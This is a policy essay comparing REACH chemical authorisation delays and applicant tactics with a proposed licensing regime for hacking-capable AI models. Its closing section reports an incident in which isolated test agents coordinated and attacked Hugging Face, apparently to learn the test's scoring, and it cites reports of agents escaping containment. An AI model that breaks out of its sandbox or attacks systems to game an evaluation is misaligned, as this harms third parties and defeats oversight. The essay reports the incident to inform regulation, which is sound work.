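RAC and SEAC have up to 14 months to finish their opinions, including the applicant's time to comment. Ten of those months are for the draft opinions, as in *Procedure for authorisation decisions*, the British version of Article 64. Wirth and colleagues set out the remaining steps. ECHA must send the final opinions to the Commission within 15 days, and the Commission then has three months to draft a decision. The total is 17 and a half months, which just fits into the 18 months between the latest application date and the sunset date. But there is no deadline for the last step, in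 which the member states vote on the draft in the REACH Committee and the Commission adopts it.

The table uses dates that Wirth and colleagues collected for their case studies, rounded to whole months.

| Applicant and substance | Months from application to opinions | Months from opinions to outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruppo Colle, sodium dichromate | 8 | 5 | Decision in December 2017 |
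| Micrometal, ammonium dichromate | 9 | 9 | Decision in May 2017 |
| INEOS Styrenics and others, a flame retardant | 11 | 12 | Decision in January 2016 |
| Hansgrohe, chromium trioxide | 9 | 18 | Decision in February 2019 |
| Blue Cube, TCE | 13 | 35 | Decision in August 2018 |
| LANXESS, chromium trioxide | 16 | 47 so far | Still pending in August 2020 |
| Grupa Azoty, DEHP | 14 | 65 | Withdrawn in April 2020 |

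The committees mostly kept to their timetable, and the long delays came afterwards. In the *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* (2024), the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, found the same pattern across all the applications so far. The Commission took 14.5 months on average to present a draft decision, although the limit is three. Only 38 of 189 completed procedures ended within a year of the committees' opinions, and some took as long as 54 months. In February 2024, another 31 procedures had been open for more than 18 months.

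It is unclear how many applicants were still waiting in 2026. CDX, a regulatory news service, reported that some cases on the Commission's list were pending adoption, although the Commission had issued several chromium decisions in late 2025 and early 2026.

### A month of waiting is a month of use

Article 56(1)(d) of REACH exempts a company from the ban until the Commission decides on its application, provided it applied at least 18 months before the sunset date. This is reasonable, because a factory that applied on time should not have to close when officials are late. But the exemption has no time limit. Grupa Azoty could lawfully supply DEHP for five years after its sunset date in February 2015 and then withdraw without ever having held an authorisation.

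ClientEarth reported that, up to that point, companies had applied before the latest application date in more than 90 per cent of cases. The extra safeguards and monitoring that the committees recommend are not binding until the Commission includes them in an authorisation.

The table shows how quickly these exemptions can build up if an authority can decide 50 applications a year and receives more than that in two of the five years. Every applicant in the table is a company that applied on time and whose sunset date has passed, and applications arrive evenly through the year.

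| Year | Applications | Decisions | Waiting at the end of the year | Extra wait for a new applicant | Company-years of use without authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 12 months | 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 24 months | 75 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 24 months | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 17 months | 85 |

The extra wait is the number of waiting applications divided by the number the authority can decide in a year. In year 4 applications are back to normal, but the wait stays at two years because the authority has no spare capacity to clear the backlog. Over the five years, companies get 285 company-years of lawful use that nobody has approved.

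ECHA's committees have had a similar backlog. In 2023 the agency received 100 applications and review reports, while the committees gave opinions on 58 uses, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Each application covers at least one use, so the backlog grew by at least 42 uses, or about nine months' work at that rate. In 2024 ECHA received applications for 57 uses and the committees dealt with 55, ChemRadar reports, so the backlog hardly changed. It shrank in 2025, when the committees gave more opinions than ECHA had estimated. They were still working on chromium in March 2026, when they adopted five opinions and agreed 11 drafts, with all 11 drafts on chromium(VI), according to CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026).

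### Why the chromium queue grew

By June 2025 companies had applied for 585 uses, including renewals, and 55 per cent of these were for chromium(VI) substances. Chromium trioxide alone accounted for 36 per cent. Doyle says the number of chromium applications "far exceeded the predictions" officials had made when they listed the substances.

One cause of the backlog is the number of small users. Companies use chromium(VI) on aircraft, taps, packaging, steel and car parts, and many relied on a supplier's authorisation until the Court of Justice annulled most of it in 2023. Sagentia Regulatory's *European Commission signals intention to regulate chromium trioxide using restriction* (2024) reported that the authorities then expected hundreds of users to apply for themselves. ECHA received about 230 applications between 2021 and 2025, nearly 90 per cent of them for chromium(VI), according to CIRS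 Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026).

The same committees review renewals, so a short authorisation soon gives them more work. CDX reports that in 2026 the Commission extended many chromium authorisations to 1 July 2030 in a single decision. A common extension saves the committees from handling many renewals at once, but it also gives each holder longer before it must justify its use again.

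ECHA reported in 2023 that the committees doing this work were losing members because member states struggled to find qualified candidates. Its management board still called the committees' capacity "a point of great concern" in ECHA's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Membership improved in 2025 after the agency raised the matter with governments.

The Commission put all pending files on hold while it waited for important court judgments, including the one on lead chromates. It then had to reassess the files under stricter rules, and it let some applicants supply information that the new rulings required.

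The Commission was also reluctant to take decisions that someone might oppose. In 2018 the two departments that jointly draft its decisions adopted a procedure to meet the three-month limit, but it worked only for uncontroversial files. The Commission asks member states for their views before it finishes a draft, and European Parliament resolutions against some drafts led to further discussion. RAC and SEAC almost always gave favourable opinions, and the Commission also feared that companies would sue if it refused authorisation despite those opinions.

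The Commission blames the delays on the number of applications, the court rulings and disagreements among member states. Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions on authorisation* reports that the Commission denied that "alleged leniency" towards applicants was a cause. In her *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* (2025), the European Ombudsman maintained the finding of maladministration and pointed out that the Commission was inconsistent, because it denied having been lenient but also said that it "no longer" used conditions to repair applications it should have refused.

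The early cases support the Ombudsman. The committees finished with Grupa Azoty's application in October 2014, two years before Sweden sued over lead chromates and long before users began applying in place of their supplier. Neither the rulings nor the users' later applications explain why the Commission had not decided by 2016. Gruppo Colle got its answer in five months while Sweden's case was pending, so the Commission could act quickly on some files. More staff would shorten the committees' queue but would do less to speed up decisions that the Commission does not want to take.

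### Who bears the cost of delay

Delay most often affects health by postponing safeguards at companies that will eventually get permission, because the committees nearly always favour permission. Betz-Chrom's plating plant was expected to cause 0.055 cancers over 12 years. If 100 similar plants waited two years, they would together cause about one cancer, and better safeguards might prevent only part of that harm. Delay also prolongs use by companies that will not get permission. This effect can be large in a single case, as with the lead pigments that stayed on sale for almost seven years after their sunset date.

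Delay also rewards weak applications. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies file incomplete dossiers to keep using a substance. She recommended that RAC and SEAC flag such applications early so that the Commission could dismiss them and end the applicants' right to continue using the substance. The Commission did not accept this recommendation. It said it had recently proposed several refusals, but in two of those cases the applicants withdrew before it could adopt the refusals.

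Meanwhile, a company that has already paid for a safer process has to compete with rivals that have not. Companies in the queue suffer too, because they cannot tell whether to invest in better fume extraction, a new process or neither. In its 2023 request for a chromium restriction, the European Commission acknowledged that the situation was harming applicants waiting for decisions.

The same queue works as a ban for latecomers. A chromium user that applies for itself today has missed the latest application date by years, so it cannot legally continue its use while it waits unless another authorisation or pending application covers it. Sagentia Regulatory warned that some users could face a period in which their work was unlawful only because the Commission had not decided in time. One factory could therefore operate legally while another with an identical process could not, depending on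 when they or their suppliers applied.

The backlog has also affected which substances the EU bans. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had become more cautious about adding substances to the Authorisation List, and it increasingly prefers restrictions, which need no individual applications. An AI authority with a long queue would have the same reason to leave a dangerous capability off its list.

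### How many applications AI would bring

The number of applications an AI authority received would depend on what the law counted as one application. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, but a developer may release several versions a year, each with several uses and many customers.

Suppose five developers each release four models above the hacking threshold each year. Each model has 60 customers and three types of use, such as testing, repair and research. A team of testers needs 30 days for each application, so it can handle about 12 a year.

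| One application covers | Calculation | Applications a year | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model version, for all uses and customers | 5 × 4 | 20 | 2 |
| One version for one type of use | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 | 5 |
| One version for one customer | 5 × 4 × 60 | 1,200 | 100 |

The middle row has slightly more applications a year than the 58 uses on which ECHA's committees gave opinions in 2023. If every developer released models as fast as Google DeepMind did in autumn 2026, when it released four in seven weeks, even the first definition would produce about 150 applications a year and require 13 teams. The bottom row resembles what happened with chromium trioxide once users had to apply for themselves.

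These estimates leave out smaller companies that adapt open-weight models. If 200 of them each produced a model above the threshold, their applications would outnumber the big developers' ten to one under the first definition. Officials underestimated the chromium caseload, and an AI authority could easily underestimate its own by counting only the big developers.

A shorter procedure for updates would help. If each developer made one full application a year and the other three versions needed only a two-week retest, five developers would create about 12 months of work for one team instead of 20 months. Customers could register under the developer's permission, as Varnholt's do, so the authority could check them without opening a separate case for each.

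If every application has a fixed deadline, a regulator needs enough capacity for busy periods, not just for the average load. The June order gives the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. With 20 releases a year at random times, three or more would fall within the same 30 days nearly a quarter of the time, which would overload two teams. Real releases are probably more clustered than this, because developers often release models in response to one another.

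The check in OpenAI's blueprint has the same weakness, because a developer may release its model if CAISI misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology says CAISI would also need test methods that do not yet exist for some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control. It suggests that government evaluators might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are so few developers.

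### Four rules for silence

Even a well-staffed authority will sometimes be late, so the law should specify what happens then.

| Rule | If the deadline passes | Who bears the cost | How an applicant could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Existing use goes on unchanged | The public | File early with a weak dossier |
| Stop | Use ends until there is a decision | The applicant and its customers | Little to gain, though rivals might try to prolong the case |
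| Deemed approval | The applicant gets full permission | The public | Apply when the evaluators are busiest |
| Provisional access | Limited use, on terms fixed in advance | Both | Settle for limited use and delay the full assessment |

Letting use continue while an application is pending is easiest to defend for a factory that may never reopen if it has to close, and whose yearly harm is small and fairly predictable. A hacking model's customers can switch to weaker tools within days and switch back later, while a single misuse could be catastrophic. Both differences favour a stricter rule for the model.

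Deemed approval is the worst choice for a dangerous capability because the applicant gets everything it asked for, including new customers, and the authority must then find grounds to withdraw the approval. Under the continue rule, the authority can at least still refuse the application.

Making applicants stop while they wait for a decision protects the public from their models, but officials face few consequences for delay. Security firms would lose their tools because the regulator is short of staff, even if attackers already have similar ones. A long queue could then turn the licensing law that legislators passed into a total ban.

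Provisional access spreads the burden, but the authority has to set the terms before it has assessed the evidence. Provisional access can also become permanent, as use pending a decision did for Grupa Azoty. It therefore needs an end date and a short test that the applicant must pass before access begins.

### Varnholt in the queue

Varnholt's draft list entry copied the REACH rule, so the 12 trial firms could keep using the model after the sunset date of 1 July 2028 for as long as the authority took to decide. The entry should allow provisional access instead. All the figures here are invented.

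Ten applications arrive by the latest application date of 1 March, and the authority can finish one a month. Varnholt's is eighth in line, so its decision comes on 1 November, four months after the sunset date. The provisional terms are the same as for the first three months of its full permission: four specialist firms have access, and an evaluator checks consent before each job. The four firms take the difficult cases from the other eight. Before provisional access begins, Varnholt's monitoring must pass the usual test of staged intrusions, and it stops 31 of 40.

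The table compares the four rules. A firm-year is one security firm using the model for a year. Each firm has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of an account. Under deemed approval, all 60 firms get access for the usual 12 months.

| Rule | Firm-years without a full assessment | Chance that a firm loses an account | Serious flaws left with the trial firms' clients, July to October |
|---|---|---|---|
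| Continue | 4 | 4 per cent | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Deemed approval | 60 | 45 per cent | 0 |
| Provisional access | 1 | 1 per cent | 4 |

Provisional access preserves most of the benefit with a quarter of the exposure that the continue rule would allow. During the three months, the four firms find about 11 serious flaws that weaker tools would miss, which is worth roughly €0.9 million to their clients. The expected harm is about €0.5 million if the monitoring works as well as it did in the test. Without any monitoring, it would be €2.2 million, more than the benefit, so Varnholt gets no provisional access if the monitoring fails.

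The rule has drawbacks. Eight firms lose direct access on 1 July although nobody has found fault with them. In October all 12 go without the model because the authority is late, which leaves their clients with about four serious flaws, at a cost of some €0.3 million. The public bears some risk from a model that officials have not finished assessing. Evaluators who spend the summer checking consent forms at the four firms cannot work on the queue.

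## How applicants shape the outcome

Officials learn most of what they know about how a chemical is used from the company that wants to keep using it. The applicant describes the use, picks the factories where measurements are taken and predicts what would happen if permission were refused. Companies often have good reasons for these choices, but each one can influence the decision even if every statement in the dossier is true.

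### One application for 1,590 plating sites

In an upstream application, a manufacturer or importer asks for permission on behalf of its customers. This saves small firms the cost of a dossier and spares the committees hundreds of cases, but the supplier has to describe factories it does not run.

In 2015 Lanxess Deutschland and other suppliers of chromium trioxide, in a consortium called CTACSub, sought permission for six uses. Sagentia Regulatory explains that Chemservice later took over leadership of the consortium from Lanxess. The permission is therefore known as the Chemservice decision. Three of the uses were mixing the chemical into products, treating tin-plated steel, and the decorative plating for which the suppliers later submitted a substitution plan. The table shows the other three, with figures from the later court judgment.

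| Use | Sites, by the suppliers' estimate | Companies that supplied exposure measurements | "Key functionalities" in the authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional chrome plating | 1,590 | 23 | 6 |
| Surface treatment in aerospace | 374 | 11, for both kinds of surface treatment | 12 |
| Surface treatment in construction, cars, metalworking and general engineering | 515 | The same 11 | 16 |

RAC could not connect the measurements to particular tasks and safeguards. It considered this a substantial weakness, because plating sites differ in layout, automation, fume extraction and the size of the parts they treat. SEAC agreed that there was no suitable alternative overall, but could not rule out that some products no longer needed the chemical. The suppliers replied that their application excluded every product for which substitution was already possible. This made their claim true by definition,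 and nobody could check it because they did not list the excluded products.

The European Parliament objected to the Commission's draft in March 2019, citing gaps in the evidence and the generic description of the uses. The objection was not binding, but the Commission removed decorative plating from the draft and authorised the other five uses in December 2020. For the three uses in the table, the authorisation covered only customers who needed at least one "key functionality", such as hardness or corrosion resistance. In July 2020 a motion in the Parliament against a draft chromium trioxide authorisation had failed on a tie of 325 votes to 325, according to Agence Europe's *By one vote, European Parliament refuses request to reject authorisation*. But in March 2021 the Parliament sued over the Chemservice decision.

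The Court of Justice ruled for the Parliament on 20 April 2023 in *Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21, reprinted in the Danish law report MRF, 2023). The Court annulled the permission for the three uses in the table and for the mixing done for them.

The court found that the exposure data were not representative. The suppliers had estimated workers' exposure at 2 micrograms per cubic metre, but RAC had refused to endorse that level as safe. By RAC's formula, 40 years at that exposure would cause about 8 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. The Commission could not treat the uncertainty as negligible, because it had described it as significant.

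The court also rejected the argument that a large number of sites could excuse limited data. If it could, the broadest applications would face the weakest test, which would be unfair to other applicants and defeat the purpose of protecting health.

The "key functionalities" did not limit the permission in practice either. They seemed to cover everything that chromium trioxide does in these uses, and the list of 16 included both electrical conductivity and electrical insulation. The Commission had set no level for any of them, so a requirement such as "hardness" excluded nothing. Each customer could decide how much performance it needed, and therefore whether an alternative existed, although the law gives that decision to the Commission alone.

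### The case for broad applications

The Commission defended industry on practical grounds, arguing that it was unreasonable to expect measurements from more than 1,500 sites, especially as their exact number was unknown when it granted permission. It said that examining alternatives for every customer or product could take thousands or even millions of assessments. This would burden small firms and exceed ECHA's capacity, so the EU would have to list fewer substances, and companies might switch to chemicals that scientists know less about. ECHA joined the case on the Commission's side.

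ECHA has since been more critical of upstream applications. In a 2025 presentation, Doyle listed them among the difficulties of the authorisation process. Applicants had taken different approaches, and the detail required was hard to reconcile with how companies in a supply chain communicate. A supplier may not know exactly how a customer uses the chemical, and the customer may not want to say.

The court accepted that requiring data from every site would remove the advantage of an upstream application, and it asked only for representative data, which is much less demanding. If 59 randomly chosen sites all keep exposure below a limit, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all sites exceed it. With 23 such sites, one can be equally confident only that fewer than about 12 per cent exceed it, or some 190 of the 1,590. If there were five distinct types of plating site,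 the suppliers could take a separate sample of 59 from each, about 300 in all, which would be expensive but possible.

Sampling works less well for alternatives, because officials can learn little about an aircraft part from a safer coating that suits a tap. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), a set of questions and answers for applicants, recommends grouping instead. Products may be grouped if they need the same function at the same level of performance and an inspector can tell which group each belongs to. Phrases such as "various items" or "for demanding sectors" are too broad. The applicant must show that conditions at sites without measurements are similar enough to those at measured sites.

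Some users can also manage without a supplier's application. The court case had not affected the consortium's permission for tin-plated steel, but nobody applied to renew it, and companies that had relied on it obtained their own permissions.

Britain has both refused and granted collective applications. Defra's *UK REACH refusal of authorisation for the Surface Engineering Association* (2025) records the rejection of a chromium trioxide application that this trade association made on behalf of a supplier, Cannock Chemicals. In March 2026, Casale authorised the use of bonding primers containing strontium chromate throughout the aerospace and defence industry "and its supply chains". This authorisation covers many companies but only one kind of product, so officials can examine the alternatives more easily.

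### Time gained by a weak application

The Commission missed the court's one-year deadline for replacing the annulled decision, so on 20 April 2024 the suppliers became applicants awaiting a decision again. Their customers could lawfully keep using the chemical, but the conditions, monitoring and notification duties in the authorisation no longer applied. There was still no new decision in May 2025, 91 months after the sunset date, and the authorisation's conditions had applied for only 40 of those months.

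There is no sign that the suppliers planned this. They applied before the deadline, as the law encourages companies to do, and officials and the courts caused the delays. The European Ombudsman is concerned that some applicants file weak dossiers to gain time. That is plausible, but a slow procedure gives sincere applicants the same advantage, so the remedy should not depend on proving a motive. Legislators could attach basic safeguards to every pending application, as in the provisional access for Varnholt.

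ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation* introduces an open letter with ChemSec that calls the annulled permission the "tip of the iceberg". The European Commission's own review partly supports this claim. It found 12 other pending applications deficient, mostly because the applicants had not justified the functions and performance they needed. The Commission asked for the missing information instead of refusing the applications. This was fair to companies that had applied under looser rules, but it gave them more time.

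### Narrow uses, predicted losses and trade secrets

Since the judgment, applicants have had to describe their uses more precisely. One authorisation published by EUR-Lex (2026) allows the Italian company Egal to etch small plastic items for household appliances, glasses, cosmetics and fashion. An inspector learns much more from this wording than from "functional chrome plating", and there is no sign that Egal chose it to exclude a competitor.

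A company could define its use by the features of its existing product, so that no other process qualifies. To address this, the Commission's guidance requires the company to give reasons for each level of performance it specifies. An applicant that says its customers would reject an alternative must provide solid evidence and show that it tried to persuade them to accept a compromise.

Applicants also predict the cost of a refusal, and ECHA found in most of its early opinions that they had exaggerated the benefits of continued use. Even an honest manager may overestimate, because managers cannot know which orders their competitors would win. Competitors can correct the estimate. When the car-parts plater Gerhardi applied to use chromium trioxide, suppliers of alternatives argued that their products would be ready sooner than Gerhardi said. The REACH Committee then supported cutting the proposed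 period from 12 years to seven, according to Chemycal. The suppliers had a reason to be optimistic too, so officials should check both sides' forecasts against how long earlier switches to alternatives took.

Confidentiality can prevent this kind of correction. ECHA has to respect the rules on access to information when it publishes details of a use, and a plater has secrets to protect, such as its recipes and its customers' names. But a competitor cannot show that its coating is good enough without knowing how thick or hard the coating must be. Outsiders can hardly tell whether an applicant is hiding more than it needs to. A reasonable rule would let the applicant keep its recipe secret but require it to publish the performance an alternative must reach.

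Companies can also move production abroad, or predict that they will. Since the ban does not cover imported finished parts, a manufacturer could close its plating line and buy the parts abroad. Relocation is not always a credible threat, as Betz-Chrom's application showed. Where it is credible, refusing authorisation may only shift exposure to the same chemical to workers abroad. The EU can prevent this by restricting the imported parts, but that requires a separate procedure and may raise prices for buyers.

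### Influence before anyone applies

Economic interests may also affect which chemicals need authorisation. In 2022 three researchers published a comparison of the Candidate List with all 22,425 substances then registered under REACH. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of listing when the others stayed the same. The factors were the chemical's hazards, its volume, the number of countries that made or imported it, and how often it appeared in 36 toxicology journals.

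The number of countries that made or imported a chemical had the largest effect on its odds of being listed. If every country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) did so, the odds were about 520 times lower than if none did. Moving from the lowest to the highest score for cancer, genetic damage and reproductive harm multiplied the odds by 184. Both figures compare extremes. Going from no country to one cut the odds to about a third on the researchers' scale, which uses the square root of the number of countries. Of the 303 substances on the list in February 2020, 144 had no producer or importer in the area.

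Governments may have chosen chemicals that no domestic company would defend, or they may have wanted to stop companies from adopting those chemicals as substitutes for others on the list. The researchers acknowledged that their method could not establish the cause.

Mörk and colleagues later objected that the analysis ignored the grouping of related substances and used tonnage data from the wrong years. In *Reply to “Proactive measures help shape the EU candidate list”*, Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2025) repeated the analysis with one substance per group and the tonnage from the year of listing, and the results hardly changed. The correlation therefore looks robust, though it does not show that any company influenced a listing. Coria and colleagues worry that the Candidate List has become mainly a list of possible bad substitutes, while many hazardous chemicals in current use remain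 off it. An AI authority could likewise end up listing only capabilities that no large developer sells yet.

### The same practices in AI

No developer has yet applied to a public authority for a REACH-style licence to supply a hazardous model, so the table separates related conduct that has already happened from what an applicant might do.

| Practice | Observed so far | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
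| One application for unlimited customers | Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone | A developer seeks a licence for "business users" and presents data from a few careful ones |
| Choosing one's own tests | Companies set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks | A developer runs many tests and submits the best result |
| Splitting a product | OpenAI's o1-mini performed well with little training compute, though nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to avoid a law | A developer sells two tools that are below the threshold separately and above it together |
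| Trade secrecy | No licensing case yet | A developer withholds failed tests as business secrets |
| Assessors paid by the applicant | The White House told developers to hire external auditors; Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators | Auditors go easy on clients to keep their business |
| Moving abroad | No licensing case yet | A developer serves customers from a country without the ban |

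The chromium suppliers' main excuse is much weaker for AI, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record who uses it and what they ask it to do. No chemical supplier can document its customers as well. The developer may still prefer to apply for a broad licence, since new customers bring revenue, but each one adds risk. At Varnholt's rate of 1 per cent per firm a year, a developer with 300 customers has a 95 per cent chance each year that at least one of them loses control of an account. An authority should therefore limit each licence to a stated number and kind of customers. If the developer sells through resellers that hide their customers' identities, it gives up its ability to document them, and the authority should not accept that as an excuse.

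A developer can mislead an authority by choosing which test results to report, even if it falsifies none of them. Monitoring that stops only half of all intrusions has about a one in 25 chance of passing Varnholt's quarterly test. If the developer runs ten separate tests and reports only the best, it has about a one in three chance of reporting a pass. Developers can have innocent reasons for repeating a test, such as fixing a bug, so the authority needs to see all the results and the reason for each repetition.

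A developer can also split its company. To stay under the draft list entry's $1 billion spending threshold, it could create two subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. The authority should add up spending across companies under common control, just as it already tests models in combination. The drawback of both rules is that some ordinary partnerships will have to take the test.

Secrecy is harder to judge in AI than in plating, because publishing a successful attack on a safeguard could help criminals as well as rivals. A developer may therefore be acting responsibly when it withholds its attack logs from the public, but this does not justify withholding them from the authority.

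It seems fair that developers should pay for their own assessments. Anthropic's draft bill would ban payments that depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an assessor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to go easy on the developer. Charlie Bullock's warning about undemanding auditors is a plausible prediction, though the market it concerns barely exists.

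### Remedies and their costs

If the authority chooses the tests itself, applicants cannot avoid the hard cases. But the authority then needs skilled staff and must keep writing new tests, because applicants can train their models to pass old ones. The authority may also misunderstand the product. Applicants should therefore be able to propose additional tests, but not remove any.

The regulator can also assign assessors at random and pay them from a common fund that developers finance. Suppose four of five approved assessors are strict and one is lenient. Each strict assessor would pass weak monitoring 4 per cent of the time, and the lenient one would pass it half the time. A developer that can choose will pick the lenient one, but random assignment cuts the chance of a pass to 13 per cent. However, the assessor chosen may know little about the product, and with so few qualified firms, conflicts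 of interest could leave only one or two available.

Publication duties help competitors and researchers find errors. For each application, the authority could publish the types of use, the number of customers, the performance an alternative must reach, and the number of tests passed and failed. This would reveal some trade secrets and require work to remove details that would help an attacker.

Penalties for omitting test results make the other duties credible. Suppose hiding a failed test is worth €10 million to a developer, and the authority would discover it one time in five. A fine below €50 million would leave concealment profitable on average. The penalty should apply only to hiding a result, never to a bad result, or developers would have a reason not to test. To avoid a penalty, a cautious developer might send the authority every document it has. A standard register, in which developers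 enter each formal test before it begins, would limit the volume.

### Retesting Varnholt's monitoring

The case for Varnholt's permission depends on a test in which its monitoring stopped 31 of 40 staged intrusions. Suppose Varnholt picked the testers, and the authority repeats the test before granting permission. It applies two of these remedies by drawing a new assessor by lot and supplying 40 intrusions that Varnholt has not seen. All the figures are invented.

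| Type of intrusion | Varnholt's testers | Assessor drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as many requests at night | 27 of 30 stopped | 18 of 20 stopped |
| Patient, imitating the employee's normal work | 4 of 10 stopped | 9 of 20 stopped |
| Total | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The monitoring performs about as well as before on each type of intrusion, and it still passes. The total is lower because the new test contains more patient intrusions. Varnholt's testers may have used mostly obvious intrusions because those are quicker to stage, not because the testers wanted to help their client.

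The difference matters because a skilled criminal would be patient. If the monitoring stops only 45 per cent of intrusions, the expected harm from ten firms is about €12 million a year, compared with €5 million at the rate in Varnholt's own test. The benefits are at most €18 million, so the authority can still grant permission, but with a much smaller margin. It therefore requires the monitoring to stop at least 13 of 20 patient intrusions before Varnholt may expand from four firms to ten.

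The new assessor needs three weeks to learn Varnholt's system, two more than the old assessor, and charges €100,000 more. Writing the unseen intrusions costs the authority another €200,000. If the authority uses both remedies for every quarterly test, they add €1.2 million a year, which Varnholt pays through the common fund.

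## Enforcing a ban on something that can be copied

Randomly assigned assessors and registers of tests help an authority deal with developers that apply. The authority also has to enforce the ban against companies that never apply and those that get permission but then ignore its conditions.

### What REACH inspectors find

Each member state enforces authorisations with its own inspectors. Under Article 126 of REACH, it also sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". National authorities plan joint inspection projects through a forum at ECHA.

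ECHA's *Forum REF-9 project report on enforcement of compliance with REACH authorisation obligations* (2023) describes one of these projects. In 2021, inspectors in 28 countries confirmed 502 cases of a company using or selling a listed substance after its sunset date. The company had no authorisation, pending application or exemption in only 3 per cent of these cases. But the inspectors found at least one breach in 40 per cent of cases, and in 26 per cent the company was breaking the conditions of its supplier's authorisation.

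Companies therefore seem to comply with the basic ban much better than with the conditions. However, the inspectors did not choose companies at random, and a firm that hides its use of a chemical is less likely to be inspected, so the true figure may be higher than 3 per cent.

Suppliers caused some of the trouble. In 35 per cent of visits to users, inspectors found that relevant conditions had not reached the user in the safety data sheet. Many inspectors also did not know enough about workplace and environmental rules to check the conditions that overlapped with those rules. They responded most often with written advice (111 cases) and administrative orders (62). Advice is a fair response to a small plater that never received its conditions, but it would do little to deter a company that ignored them on purpose.

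In a later project, authorities in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks on imports in 2024. ECHA's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025) found that 32 per cent of the substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, as did 7 per cent of substances imported on their own. Of the restricted substances checked, 16 per cent did not comply with the rules. The project mainly tested compliance with registration and restriction. Inspectors checked authorisation in only 21 cases and found it missing or expired in four, a result ECHA calls inconclusive.

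The project does show the value of checking goods at the border. When inspectors found a breach before customs had released the goods, 88 per cent of the goods never reached the market. Online shopping weakens this check because officials struggle to inspect enough of the parcels that foreign sellers send directly to consumers, according to the Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026). The Commission said in April 2026 that it would not pursue its planned revision of REACH during the current mandate, and promised stronger enforcement against non-compliant imports.

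Better border checks would not close the gap for finished goods, such as taps and car parts, that foreign factories make with a listed substance. Even a restriction on the goods may not close it. A chrome-plated tap has a layer of chromium metal but may contain none of the chromium trioxide that the plater used, so a customs laboratory might find nothing wrong. The EU would have to regulate how the foreign factory made the tap. Software raises the same difficulty, since a program written abroad with a banned model may contain no trace of the model.

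### One leak is enough

A plating plant that evades the ban has to keep buying chromium trioxide. Suppose it gets a delivery every month, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one. Over a year, they have a 72 per cent chance of catching at least one delivery (1 − 0.9^12). Someone who steals a model's weights needs to do it only once, so the same inspectors would have a 10 per cent chance of catching the theft.

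The weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Inspectors can seize an illegal drum of solvent, and any drum they miss will eventually be used up. Seizing one copy of an AI model does not affect the other copies, and running them does not use them up. However, someone who steals a large model still needs expensive chips to run it at scale, which limits what most thieves can do with it and gives inspectors physical equipment to look for.

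### Danger inside the developer

REACH authorisation governs supply and use and exempts small-scale research, but an AI model can do serious harm while it is still in the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant each agent, a copy of a model working on a task, to be isolated from the others. But about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

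The model behind most of this activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a licence to sell would never have covered it. The company had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The draft list entry for hacking models does cover a developer's own use, but it would forbid developers from running a test that the law requires. They would have to test for hacking ability with the safeguards off, as OpenAI was doing in the incident, but the entry exempts only tests by the authority or its approved evaluators. Legislators could let developers run the test on machines with no physical connection to the outside, once an inspector has checked them. Testing would become slower, because agents often need to download software and somebody would have to load it in advance.

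This precaution matters in practice. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Researchers also think that better security controls alone will not prevent escapes as agents improve.

Some models may never leave the developer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how widely staff share this view, but an Anthropic spokesperson agreed on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills also reports a debate about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A law that licensed only release would encourage developers to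 keep models internal, since they could use them for their own research without applying for a licence.

### Foreign models and open weights

When the EU refuses to authorise a chemical, it protects workers in the EU even if factories elsewhere keep using it, because the fumes harm people near where it is used. A regional ban on a hacking model gives much less protection, because a criminal in another country can use a foreign model to attack a hospital inside the region. If the foreign developer has published the weights, nobody can cut off the criminal's access by closing an account.

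How long a licence matters therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares the two groups on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated that estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in late October.

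The gap is shorter for general ability, at a little over four months according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). The report also finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection is very uncertain because a single strong closed release can restore the gap, and Mozilla advocates open models.

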